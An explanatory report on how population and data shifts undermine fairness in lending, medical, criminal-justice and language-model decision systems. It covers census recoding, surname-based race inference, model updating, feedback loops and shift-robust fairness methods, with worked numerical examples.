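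Later experiments support the finding about states. Taturyan and colleagues trained models on Californian data and tested them in 11 other states, where white residents made up 68% to 95% of the population. Two standard methods for evening out error rates left a larger gap than permitted in every state. In *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026), three standard methods, trained in California to predict public health insurance, gave almost the same results as an ordinary model in all eight test states. The paper's own method was fairer in all eight but lost its lead in predictive performance in Florida, Georgia and Texas, where public coverage is much less common. A likely reason is that these states, unlike California, had not expanded Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, so two people with identical records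 could differ in coverage because of their states' laws. Both papers proposed new methods, so their tests may not have shown the older ones at their best.

An auditor's pass mark, like a model, may not suit a population other than the one it was developed for. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) argues that anyone who applies one population's threshold to another is auditing under distribution shift, and should have to justify the threshold for the new population.

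Researchers still use the old dataset. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) lists it among the three most common tasks in the field, and both of the 2026 experiments in California used it alongside the newer data.

### When the categories change

Reweighting assumes that a group's name means the same thing in the dataset and in the census. That assumption failed for multiracial people in the 2020 US census, which counted 33.8 million of them (10.2% of the population), up from 9 million (2.9%) in 2010. The American Community Survey had put their share at only 3.4% in 2019.

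Starr and Pao (2024), in *The Multiracial Complication*, argue that most of the jump in the multiracial population was a statistical illusion. In 2020, for the first time, the census form asked people who ticked "white" or "Black" to write in their origins. An algorithm then added a race if one of those origins didn't match the race they had ticked. Someone who ticked only "white" was counted as white and "some other race" if they wrote "Argentina", and as white and Black if they wrote "South African", although most South Africans in the United States are white.

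The age pattern supports their argument. The multiracial count rose by almost 700% among people aged 65 or over, and by less among the young. If more mixed births or a new sense of identity had caused the increase, it should have been largest among the young. The number of multiracial Hispanics rose from 3.0 million to 20.3 million, which accounts for about 70% of the whole increase.

Ventura and Flores (2025), in *The "Rise" of Multiracials?*, estimated the effect of the new procedures by recoding Hispanic people's answers in the 2020 and 2021 ACS to approximate the 2010 rules. They found that the procedures had doubled the measured multiracial share of the population and multiplied it by seven among Hispanics. As a check, they looked at the Current Population Survey, whose procedures had barely changed, and found no such jump. They also found some real growth, since later generations were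 more often multiracial than earlier ones.

If the new procedures doubled the 2020 figure, they account for about 5 of the 7.3 percentage points of growth since 2010. The comparison with the 2019 survey suggests that they account for more. Ventura and Flores adjusted only the answers of Hispanics, so their estimate leaves out non-Hispanics who, for example, ticked "white" and listed "Cherokee" among their origins. Nobody outside the Census Bureau could settle the matter, because the bureau had not published how many people the algorithm recoded.

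A lender's customer survey that is 3.4% multiracial would now look badly unrepresentative beside the census figure of 10.2%. To correct this, an analyst would count each multiracial customer three times. But these customers chose two races themselves, and most of the people they would represent chose only one on the census.

Recoding can also change an impact ratio directly. Suppose 1,000 loan applicants ticked "white" and 50 ticked two races. The lender then adopts the census algorithm, which moves 200 of the white applicants into the multiracial group. The lender had approved 110 of those 200.

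| | White applicants approved | Multiracial applicants approved | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By people's own answers | 710 of 1,000 (71%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 0.99 |
| After recoding | 600 of 800 (75%) | 145 of 250 (58%) | 0.77 |

The lender now fails the four-fifths rule on the same decisions. Many audits avoid most of this problem by putting all Hispanic people in one group, whatever their race. Some of the problem remains, because the Census Bureau also recoded as Hispanic some people who had said they were not.

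A much smaller change had a similar effect in Mexico. Ventura and Flores cite research showing that slightly rewording the ethnic identity question in the 2010 census more than doubled the self-identified Indigenous population. An employer whose workforce had matched the earlier census would have appeared, against the 2010 census, to employ less than half the expected share of Indigenous people.

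The next change to the American categories is already law, but its future is unclear. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the categories for federal data, and in March 2024 it revised them for the first time since 1997. Agencies must now ask one combined question about race and ethnicity, with a new category for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin (OMB, 2024). The old standards count those people as white, so if a lender refused them unusually often, the data would show only a slightly lower approval rate for white applicants.

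The combined question will also change the other groups. Starr and Pao report that in a 2015 test, 19% of Hispanics identified as white alone when asked one question, compared with about half when asked two.

OMB (2025) confirmed that the new standards were still in effect, but the government has repeatedly delayed them. Agencies originally had until March 2029 to comply and now have until September 2029, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). OMB (2026) gave them until March 2027 to submit their plans. Some agencies have already changed their surveys, but in May 2026 the Census Bureau dropped its plan to change the ACS in 2027 and kept the 1997 standards. For several years, auditors may have to compare applicants classified under one set of categories with a population classified under the other.

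In September 2026, the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) proposed the larger change of no longer asking about race in the 2030 census. The Bureau could still ask about race in the ACS and take people's race from other government records. Contreras (2026), in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*, notes that the Bureau has not explained how it would produce detailed counts that way. In mid-November the rule was still a proposal, and two former officials, Graves and Santos (2026), were urging the Bureau to abandon it in *New U.S. census rule could damage electoral democracy*.

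### Inferring race from a name and an address

Census data matter even more when an auditor has to rely on estimates of people's race, as in the Upstart audit. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each of six groups: white, Black, Hispanic, Asian or Pacific Islander, Native American and multiracial. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) gives the rule:

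probability of a group, given name and address ∝ share of the group with that surname × group's share of the neighbourhood

The auditor calculates this product for each group and then scales the results to add up to 1. The rule uses the share of each group that has a given surname, but surname tables usually list each group's share of the people with that surname. Dividing the listed figure by the group's share of the national population gives a number proportional to the one in the rule.

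This example uses someone called Smith in a neighbourhood that is 70% white and 30% Black, and ignores other groups. The racial shares among Smiths come from *What are the 5,000 Most Common Last Names in the U.S.?*, and the national shares come from the 2010 census.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people called Smith | 70.9% | 23.1% |
| Share of the US population | 63.7% | 12.2% |
| First row divided by second | 1.11 | 1.89 |
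| Share of the neighbourhood | 70% | 30% |
| Product of the last two rows | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Estimated probability | 58% | 42% |

The estimated chance that the person is white is 71% from the name alone, 70% from the address alone, and 58% from both together. Adding the name lowers the estimate from the address because Smith is more common among Black Americans than among white Americans.

Even correct probabilities can give the wrong gap. Suppose 100 Smiths apply from such neighbourhoods, 58 of them white and 42 Black, and the lender approves 70% of the white applicants and 50% of the Black ones. About 62% of the Smiths get a loan. The auditor can't tell which Smiths are which, so each approval counts as 0.58 of a white approval and 0.42 of a Black one. Both groups then appear to have an approval rate of 62%, and the 20-point gap disappears. Other names and addresses are more informative,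 so the measured gap across all applicants shrinks but doesn't disappear. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) warns that standard methods often underestimate disparities for this kind of reason.

Errors can also exaggerate a gap. The rule assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group. *STRATA* (2025) summarizes work by Argyle and Barber, who found that errors depend on income and that BISG often classifies members of minorities in affluent areas as white. Suppose the lender approves 70% of white applicants, 70% of Black applicants in affluent areas and 45% of other Black applicants. If a fifth of Black applicants live in affluent areas, the true Black approval rate is 50%. If the auditor counts that fifth as white, the measured rate is 45%, and the measured gap is 25 points instead of 20.

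*STRATA* also cites a study of small-business lending by Greenwald and colleagues, who found that such errors biased the measured gap in approvals by up to 43%. For a true gap of 10 percentage points, a 43% bias would be an error of about 4 points.

Old data make these errors worse. If the neighbourhood in the Smith example has gone from 30% to 60% Black since the last census, the true chance that a Smith there is Black is 72%, but an auditor using the old figures will still estimate 42%.

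Surname tables go out of date more slowly but get replaced less often. Until the Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) came out in April 2026, the newest tables described 2010. Newsday reported that most of the surnames that grew fastest between 2010 and 2020 were Asian, led by Zhang, Liu and Wang. An old table causes little error for a name like Zhang, which was already a strong sign of Asian origin, but more for a name like Lee, which several groups share, because immigration changes the proportion of Lees who belong to each group. The tables also leave out names with fewer than 100 holders, many of which belong to minorities.

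Intermarriage weakens the link between surname and race. A Korean American woman who marries a Mr Smith and takes his name will probably count as white or Black in an audit, and so may their children. As such marriages become more common, an old surname table will overstate how well a surname predicts race.

The next example shows how this could affect an audit that gives each applicant a single label. The lender approves 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants. With current tables, 20% of the applicants labelled Black are white, and 10% of those labelled white are Black. Old tables raise these error rates to 30% and 15%. The labelling errors are unrelated to who gets a loan.

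| | Approved, labelled Black | Approved, labelled white | Gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | 50% | 70% | 20 points | 0.71 |
| Current tables | 54% | 68% | 14 points | 0.79 |
| Old tables | 56% | 67% | 11 points | 0.84 |

With the old tables, the lender passes the four-fifths rule. If an auditor kept using the same tables, the lender would seem to become fairer as they aged.

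Researchers have proposed corrections. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) adjusts the predictions so that their totals match each state's racial makeup in the Current Population Survey. This keeps the totals up to date, but like reweighting by group, it can still misjudge who belongs to a group even when the group's size is right. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* instead estimates the gap with a model that assumes surnames are related to the outcome only through race. That assumption would fail if, for example, loan officers reacted to the names themselves.

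All of these methods use surname tables, which require race data on nearly everyone in the country because many surnames have only a few hundred holders. The American Community Survey (ACS) samples too few people to replace the census for this purpose. If the Census Bureau stops asking about race in 2030, the 2020 tables may be the last based on self-reported race, and auditors could be using them for a long time.

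## Does updating the model restore fairness?

The usual remedy for an outdated model is to update it with newer data. This can correct errors that affect all groups alike, but errors that affect one group are harder to correct, because most updates are designed for the whole population and the new data often result from the old model's decisions.

### Four kinds of update

The simplest update adjusts the overall level of the predictions. If 12% of patients had a complication when a hospital built its model and 9% do now, the hospital can multiply every patient's predicted odds by the single factor that brings the average prediction to 9%. This correction is exact for label shift, provided the odds of a complication have changed by the same factor in every group.

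Recalibration can also stretch or compress the scores, in case the high ones have become too high and the low ones too low. A common method fits two numbers, a and b, to recent outcomes:

logarithm of the new odds = a + b × logarithm of the old odds

Adjusting the level changes only *a*. Retraining keeps the model's design but relearns from recent data how the features relate to the outcome, so it can respond to concept shift. Replacement means switching to a different model, which may use other features or come from another company.

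As long as b is positive, neither a level adjustment nor this kind of recalibration changes how the model ranks people. If a hospital offers extra care to the 500 patients with the highest scores, it will pick the same 500 after the update, and any gaps in selection and error rates will stay the same. If it instead offers care to everyone above a fixed score, some patients will cross the cut-off, and the gaps can grow or shrink.

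Retraining is more flexible than recalibration, but Davis and colleagues warned in 2022 that it throws away what the old model had learned, can overfit, and may perform no better. Licences for commercial models may forbid hospitals to recalibrate or retrain them, and hospitals have switched such tools off because of local evidence of drift.

### An update fitted to the majority

Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk of a complication for each of 1,000 patients, 900 in group A and 100 in group B. The hospital then resets that score to match the current complication rate of all 1,000. The table shows the result for four sets of true risks. Errors are in percentage points, and a plus sign means the score is too high.

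| True risk now | Updated score | Error for group A, before → after | Error for group B, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 20%, B 20% | 20% | +10 → 0 | +10 → 0 |
| A 20%, B 30% | 21% | +10 → +1 | 0 → −9 |
| A 30%, B 50% | 32% | 0 → +2 | −20 → −18 |
| A 20%, B 40% | 22% | +10 → +2 | −10 → −18 |

The update corrects the score for both groups only if they still have the same risk. If group A's risk fell and group B's didn't, a score that was right for group B becomes nine points too low. If only group B's risk rose, the update barely helps group B. The new score is a weighted average of the two groups' risks, so group B's error is always 90% of the difference between those risks, and group A's is 10%. The average squared error, which developers commonly try to minimize, falls in all four cases.

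Davis and colleagues saw something similar in veterans' hospitals, where recalibrating the pneumonia model helped men, the large majority, more than women.

The obvious remedy is to correct each group separately. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, a 2026 study of lung cancer, adjusted the level of a model's predictions at each hospital and left the rest of the model unchanged. Correcting by race or sex is harder. With only 100 patients in group B, an observed complication rate of 30% has a 95% interval from about 21% to 39%, so the correction could be mostly noise. US law also bars lenders from using an applicant's race in their decisions. A retrained model can distinguish the groups without group labels if they differ in other features, but 90% of its training data still come from group A.

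An overall score can also hide an improvement for one group. *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models* compared an ordinary survival model with one trained to prioritize the groups it served worst. It used the Brier score, which is roughly the average squared difference between predicted and actual survival, so lower is better. Across all patients, both models scored 0.287. Among Black patients, the score fell from 0.367 with the ordinary model to 0.197 with the second, while it rose slightly for white and Asian patients. A hospital that chose its update by the overall score would have had no reason to prefer either model.

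### How a system shapes its own data

A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, a problem researchers call selective labels. Suppose a lender requires a predicted repayment chance of 70%, and 100 applicants from group B are scored at 75%. In a bad year only 60 of them repay, so the lender retrains its model, their score falls to 60%, and people like them stop getting loans. If their repayment rate would recover to 80% a year later, the lender has no new loans to them that would show it. It may have data on similar applicants with higher scores, but these could all belong to group A.

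Updating a lending model removes errors in a group's favour more reliably than errors against it, because the lender soon sees people with inflated scores default but doesn't see whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The lender could counter this by approving a few applicants below the cut-off at random, though some of them would default.

Updating a medical model on recent outcomes can undo its benefit if the model has helped change those outcomes. Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% risk of returning to hospital. The model flags them, nurses call them, and only 15 return. If the hospital recalibrates the model on these outcomes, it will give similar patients a score of 15%, the nurses will stop calling them, and 40 out of 100 will return the next year. Davis and colleagues describe this as updating away a useful signal. Recalibration could also create a gap between groups. If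 the nurses speak only English, the calls will help patients who don't speak it less. A recalibrated score that averages over everyone will then overstate the risk for English speakers who receive calls and understate it for the other patients.

Police records depend on where the police look. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) cites a model by Ensign and colleagues in which police watch high-crime neighbourhoods more closely and so record more crime there. For example, two districts might have the same number of offences, but 60% of recorded crime comes from the first. If the police send 60% of their patrols there, and each patrol records equally many offences, the first district will again account for 60% of recorded crime. Retraining on these records will never show that the districts have the same number of offences. If the police instead send 80%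 of patrols to whichever district has more recorded crime, that district's share of recorded crime will rise to 80%.

People also change their behavior in response to a scoring rule. If a credit score rises with the number of accounts a person holds, applicants with money or good advice may open accounts they don't need. The number of accounts then predicts repayment less well, and applicants who didn't know to open extra accounts rank lower, although they are no riskier than before.

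### When a fairness rule helps, stalls or harms

Updating sometimes means adding a fairness constraint, and Liu and colleagues built a simple model of what happens to the constrained group afterwards. A bank lends to the people with the highest scores first. Borrowers who repay gain points on their credit score, those who default lose points, and people who get no loan stay where they are. The change in a group's average score is the sum, over all score levels, of

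share of the group at that score × chance of a loan × expected change in score for a borrower

In a hypothetical disadvantaged group, 20% of people have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, 30% have a 70% chance, and 50% have a 50% chance. Repayment adds 50 points and default subtracts 100, so the expected changes are +35, +5 and −25 points. The bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so on its own it would lend only to the safest 20%.

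| Share of the group that gets a loan | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| 20% (the bank's own choice) | +7.0 |
| 50% | +8.5 |
| 56% | +7.0 |
| 84% | 0 |
| 90% | −1.5 |

These points form a curve that rises, peaks and then falls, which Liu and colleagues call the outcome curve. A fairness rule that raises lending to 50% helps the group. Above 56%, the group does worse than it would have without the rule. At 84%, its average score does not change, and above that the average falls, so the rule does active harm.

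Neither demographic parity nor equal opportunity is always safer for the disadvantaged group. Demographic parity pushes the group's lending rate towards the other group's. When the disadvantaged group is small, the bank will find it cheaper to make bad loans to a few people than to refuse many profitable customers, so the small group's rate ends up close to the majority's. If the majority's rate is 90%, the small group's average falls, although the bank would pass a parity audit on the day it made the loans. Equal opportunity can also raise lending far enough to lower the group's average. It can instead make the bank lend less to the group than it would have by choice, if the bank was already reaching a larger share of good borrowers there than in the other group.

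In this model, a profit-seeking bank never lowers the group's average score, assuming it stops lending before the borrowers' expected gain turns negative. If the bank underestimates the group, it lends too little to begin with, which leaves more room for a fairness rule to help. Liu and colleagues tested the model on real credit scores from 2003, but they had to assume how scores respond to loans. They also followed only one round of lending, and they acknowledge that over longer periods the economy may matter more than the bank's policy.

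### Retraining until nothing changes

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study repeated retraining in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. In their lending example, a bank charges risky applicants more interest, which makes them more likely to default. They assume that the distribution of data depends on which model is deployed, and retraining means finding the best model for the data that the last one produced. A model is performatively stable if it is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining returns the same model.

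The original example is a biased coin, but the same formula fits a bank with two equally common kinds of applicant. If the bank predicted a 50% risk for everyone, 70% of applicants with risky files and 30% of those with safe files would default. Because the prediction affects the interest rate, each percentage point above 50% raises the default rate by 0.2 points, and each point below 50% lowers it by the same amount.

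| | Predicted risk, risky files | Default rate that follows |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 70% | 74% |
| After one retraining | 74% | 74.8% |
| After two | 74.8% | 74.96% |
| Stable point | 75% | 75% |

Safe files move the other way, from 30% to 25%. At the stable point the scores are perfectly calibrated, so an auditor checking calibration would find no error. But the gap in default rates between risky and safe applicants has grown from 40 percentage points to 50, and the bank's own pricing caused the extra 10. Retraining has restored calibration while making the wider gap look like a difference between the applicants themselves. If one group has more risky files, the pricing also causes part of that group's higher default rate.

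A different model would serve the bank better than the stable one. When a model's own effect on outcomes is counted, the one with the lowest squared error would predict a default rate of 83% for risky files and produce a rate of 77%. It overstates the risk because more extreme outcomes are easier to predict, and it widens the difference to 53 points. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a stable point close to this optimum if the loss function is well behaved and small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. Without such conditions, retraining may never settle, and Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can be far from optimal.

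Performative prediction makes few assumptions about why people respond to a model. As the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains, it assumes that small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data, whereas models of strategic behaviour start from what each person wants. It also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which excludes the effects of recessions, new laws and any other outside change.

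### Feedback in practice

There is little field evidence on how much these loops change gaps between groups, and it doesn't show that they always make the gaps worse. Davis and colleagues found that Vanderbilt's suicide-risk model kept nearly the same positive predictive value among patients like its original ones after more than a year of use, so doctors' responses probably didn't have a large effect on the data. But the hospital had not yet retrained the model, and the figures don't compare groups.

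Another Vanderbilt model, which predicts readmission, shows how hard it is to recognize feedback. The ratio of actual to predicted readmissions had no clear trend for two and a half years, then seemed to fall. The hospital may have become better at keeping patients well, or the model may have become less accurate, and the ratio alone isn't enough to tell which. If care had improved, recalibrating the model would hide the improvement.

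People's responses can also move a gap to where nobody is measuring it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) cites research on ride-hailing platforms that changed what drivers could see about a passenger before accepting. Discrimination disappeared from drivers' first responses and appeared in cancellations after they accepted.

A gap can widen without feedback, as PATTERN's overprediction for Black men did before the prison service used the tool. New data can also mislead, even when the model had no part in creating them. In Cook County, the reassessment used data from a price boom that was about to slow down.

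### New versions of language models

A growing number of products replace the purpose-built model with a large language model, the kind of general text system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An employer or lender sends the application and instructions to a company such as OpenAI or Google, and the model returns a decision. That company controls the updates, so a single update can make an audit out of date without the employer or lender knowing.

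Facchini tested this by asking models to fund start-ups whose founders differed only in name, pronouns and university. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was available under the same dated name in September 2025 and September 2026. The average advantage it gave founders from elite universities fell from about €17,000 to €13,000, and an advantage for French names over white American ones disappeared. The overall pattern changed by more than chance would explain, although no single change passed the strictest test, and the 2025 records contain no independent confirmation of which model answered. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 changed faster. In five weeks, under an unchanged name, the advantage it gave founders from elite universities nearly doubled from about €37,000.

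Facchini chose to track elite education, which isn't a protected characteristic, because its effect was large enough to follow. Updates can also change bias involving protected characteristics. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a switch it announced in its changelog. In Facchini's tests, the advantage for female founders was 0.25 standard deviations with the older model and 0.47 with the newer one. Facchini also found that vendors promise between zero and six months' notice before retiring a model, that two vendors that promised six months gave three, and that no contract guaranteed a stable model.

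Other researchers have compared models by giving them the same test. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave 14 models the same 24,024 pairs of job applications, with the two applications in each pair differing only in whether the name was typically Black or white. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and a version that another developer had adapted for finance. It used 8,373 real mortgage applications and changed only the neighbourhood's income and minority share, so that each applicant appeared once in a minority area and once in a white one. The table gives differences in percentage points.

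| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Callbacks, white minus Black | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023): +2.1 | GPT-4o mini (2024): −0.6; GPT-5.4 mini (2026): −0.1 (could be chance) |
| Callbacks, men minus women | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023): +1.9 | GPT-5.4 mini (2026): +0.1 (could be chance) |
| Mortgage denials in New York, Hispanic minus white areas | Llama 3.1 8B: +20.6 | Finance version: +13.1 |
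| Start-ups funded, elite minus other universities | DeepSeek V3.1 (2025): +7 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026): +33 |

The hiring bias reversed direction between OpenAI's 2023 and 2024 models and then nearly vanished. Gao and colleagues see a general change between generations, since none of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. They may be right, but they tested only one model from 2023. How much a 2.1-point gap matters in practice depends on the callback rate. If the favoured group's rate is 50%, the impact ratio is 0.96, but if it is 10%, the ratio is 0.79, which fails the four-fifths rule.

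In lending, updating the model changed the size of the bias but not its direction. The New York figures imply approval ratios of 0.69 for the original Llama model and 0.79 for the finance version, so the adaptation helped, but both ratios are below 0.8. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, also found that Black mortgage applicants got worse recommendations than identical white applicants across eight models from several generations.

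Replacing a model can reduce bias on one measure and increase it on another, as happened with the DeepSeek models. Among founders who got money, the elite advantage fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, but the gap in who got funded grew almost fivefold. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported a large improvement.

A model's results on one task may not hold on another. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black applicants more than any other model in the hiring test, by 3 points, yet had the largest gaps against minority areas in the mortgage test. An instruction to be fair may also work in one test but not another. Telling the model to "use no bias" removed the approval gap in Bowen and colleagues' main experiment, but such instructions sometimes widened the gap in Agarwal and colleagues' tests.

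Newer versions are not reliably fairer. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) asked five generations of OpenAI models to invent characters and found that most of the stereotyping it measured declined up to GPT-4o, then often rose again in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), every gender bias detected in six models favoured women. The study suggests that safety training may have overcorrected, but didn't test this.

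These studies may disagree partly because they used different tests. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five current models to assess job and loan applications and to prioritize emergency patients, and found no racial gap that remained after correcting for the number of comparisons. In all three tasks, the ratings firmly ruled out a gap of the size reported elsewhere, but the rankings did so only in hiring. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any effect of race they measured. An auditor comparing two versions of a model therefore has to use the same applications, question format and order for both, or a change in the test may look like a change in the model.

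## Can a model be built so that its fairness survives change?

Updating corrects a model after a change, often with data that the old model influenced. Researchers have also tried to account for the change in advance, or at least before the new outcomes are known. Their methods differ mainly in what the developer must know about the change.

### Reweighting old records

Importance weighting is the standard correction for covariate shift. It gives each old record a weight:

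weight = share of the new population with these features ÷ share of the old data with these features

This requires the new population's features but not its outcomes. In the earlier court example, defendants had scores of 0.2, 0.6 or 0.9, and the court flagged those with the two higher scores.

| Score | Old share | New share | Weight | Would not reoffend, per 100 old defendants | The same after weighting |
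|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 30% | 0.60 | 40 | 24 |
| 0.6 | 30% | 50% | 1.67 | 12 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 20% | 1.00 | 2 | 2 |

The old false positive rate was 14 out of 54, or 26%. The weighted rate is 22 out of 46, or 48%, which matches the tool's actual rate after the change. An auditor could have calculated it as soon as the mix changed, without waiting to see who reoffended. A developer can also train a new model with these weights, so that mistakes about the kinds of people who have become more common count for more.

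Most datasets have too many features for anyone to count every combination, so analysts often train a second model to distinguish old records from new ones. If the two samples are the same size and this model estimates a 75% chance that a record is new, records like it are three times as common in the new population, so its weight is 3.

The method fails when the old data contain hardly anyone from a group that later grows. Suppose 10 of a lender's 10,000 old records belong to recent immigrants, who now make up a fifth of applicants. The method gives each of those 10 records a weight of 200. If the model misjudged 3 of the 10, its estimated error rate for recent immigrants is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 60%.

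The effective sample size, a standard measure of this problem, is roughly the number of records divided by one plus the variance of the weights. The variance here is almost 40, so the 10,000 records provide about as much information on the new population as 246 equally weighted ones. If the old data contained no recent immigrants, calculating their weight would require dividing by zero. Taturyan and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every group's share stays above a fixed minimum.

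### A training method that can decline

*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents Shifty, a method designed for developers who have no data from the new population. It covers changes in the share of people in each category of a demographic attribute, such as sex or region, and assumes that the people within each category otherwise stay the same. The attribute can differ from the one that defines the groups to protect. For example, a developer might want a model to stay fair between races even if the share of women changes.

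Shifty works in five steps:

1. The developer chooses a fairness limit, a confidence level and a range for each category's future share.
2. Shifty splits the data into two parts.
3. It trains a candidate model on the first part, with a penalty for models that look unfair under the worst mix in the range.
4. On the second part, it reweights the records to the possible mixes and searches for the highest upper confidence limit on the model's unfairness.
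5. It returns the model if that figure is within the fairness limit. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

The split is necessary because a model chosen for looking fair on certain records will tend to look fairer on them than it is.

Suppose a lender wants to refuse at most 20% of the women who would repay. A candidate model refuses 10% of such women in cities and 26% in rural areas. Rural women make up a quarter of the test records, but their share may grow. The table shows the 95% upper limits that Shifty would calculate.

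| Highest rural share the lender allows for | Wrong refusals at that share | Upper limit with 400 women | Upper limit with 4,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (no change) | 14% | 16.9% | 14.9% |
| 50% | 18% | 22.2% | 19.3% |
| 75% | 22% | 28.1% | 23.9% |

If the lender allows for a rural share of up to 50%, Shifty rejects this model with 400 records and accepts it with 4,000. At 75%, more data cannot help, because the model would actually break the limit. A method that ignored the possible shift would accept the model in every row.

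At 95% confidence, Shifty guarantees at most a 5% chance of returning an unfair model across all runs, including those where it declines to return one. Declining counts as fair, so a program that always declined would meet the same guarantee. If Shifty returned a model only one time in ten, half of the models it returned could be unfair without breaking the guarantee. Giguere and colleagues therefore also measured how often Shifty declined, and found that it rarely did when it had enough data.

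The Shifty method was tested on the Adult dataset and on the records of 43,303 students at a Brazilian university. In the Adult tests, the fairness limits protected Black and white people while the share of women changed. Earlier methods sometimes broke their fairness limits after the shift, but Shifty's models did not. All the samples came from fixed populations in which only the shares changed, so the method's main assumption was true by design. The tests therefore check whether the procedure works under that assumption, but don't show how often real populations change in that way.

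Giguere and colleagues also reported no loss of accuracy when Shifty had enough data. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues repeated the experiments for *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (2023) and confirmed the fairness result but not the accuracy result. Shifty and its competitors had used different types of classifier and different training procedures, which made their accuracy hard to compare.

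### How far can a gap grow?

A developer who already has a model may want to know how much harm a shift could do. Chen, Raab and colleagues derive upper bounds in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022). Their bound for label shift, written here for two groups, is:

new parity gap ≤ old parity gap + (largest change in A's base rate × |TPR − FPR| in A) + (largest change in B's base rate × |TPR − FPR| in B)

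This follows from the earlier formula, in which a change in the base rate changes the selection rate by that amount times TPR − FPR. The bound assumes that the two groups' selection rates move apart as far as possible. Suppose a model has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups, both groups start with a repayment rate of 50%, and the lender expects neither repayment rate to change by more than 20 percentage points.

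| Change in group A's repayment rate | Change in group B's repayment rate | Actual new gap | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20 points | −20 points | 24 points | 24 points |
| None | −20 points | 12 points | 24 points |
| −20 points | −20 points | 0 points | 24 points |

The bound is exact when the groups move in opposite directions but much too high when they move together, which seems more likely in a recession.

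For covariate shift, the bound uses importance weights calculated separately for each group:

increase in the parity gap ≤ sum over the groups of √(selection rate × (1 − selection rate) × variance of the weights)

The change in a group's selection rate equals the covariance between the weights and the model's decisions. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two variables' standard deviations, and that product is the square root in the formula.

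In the court example, the old selection rate was 50% and the variance of the weights was 0.213, so the bound is 23 points. The actual change was 20 points, from 50% to 70%. The variance that shrinks the effective sample size also loosens the bound. With weights as uneven as in the immigrant example, the bound would be about 315 points, which is useless because a selection rate cannot change by more than 100 points.

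Chen and colleagues compared the bounds with data on about 1.6 million people from the American Community Survey. They trained models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 and compared women with men. They then reused the models in other states, and reused models from 2014 in the same states in 2018. Between states, the features differed far more than the outcome, so they applied the covariate-shift bound. They applied the label-shift bound over time because the outcome had changed far more than the features, probably because pay rose while the $50,000 threshold did not.

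For shifts over time, the bound was higher than the actual change in the parity gap but of the same order of magnitude. In the plots for California and Texas, both are at most a few percentage points. For shifts between states, the parity bound was useful only for some choices of cut-off. The data matched the assumptions only approximately, so a bound that worked in these tests might fail in others. A developer in 2014 would also have had to guess the size of the coming shift.

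Other certificates have similar conditions. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022) calculates a certificate for populations within a stated distance of the training data. Its version for general shifts assumes that the model's loss is bounded and that the shift inside each subpopulation stays below a limit.

### Correcting scores before outcomes are known

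Asiaee and Aryan propose a method, TAP-GPPS, that can be used once new applicants have arrived, before anyone knows who will repay. It assumes label shift within each group.

The first step is to estimate each group's new base rate. In the earlier label-shift example, the model approved 80% of people who would repay and 20% of those who would default, and group B's approval rate fell to 38%. If r is group B's new repayment rate, then 0.38 = 0.8r + 0.2(1 − r), so r is 0.30. The paper also uses a second estimator, which starts with a guess at the base rate, corrects all the scores to match, takes their average as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing.

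TAP-GPPS then corrects each score:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate ÷ odds of the old base rate)

For group B, a score of 0.70 becomes 0.50.

Finally, the method finds a cut-off for each group that gives every group the same approval rate. It repeats this for a series of approval rates and keeps the one with the lowest estimated error. It can estimate the error without new outcomes because, under its assumption, the true and false positive rates at each cut-off carry over from the old data.

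Asiaee and Aryan tested it on the Adult dataset after resampling the records to create label shifts of different sizes.

| New base rates in the two groups | Parity gap with the old model | Parity gap with TAP-GPPS | Accuracy with TAP-GPPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 25% | 14.9 points | 0.4 points | 85.0% |
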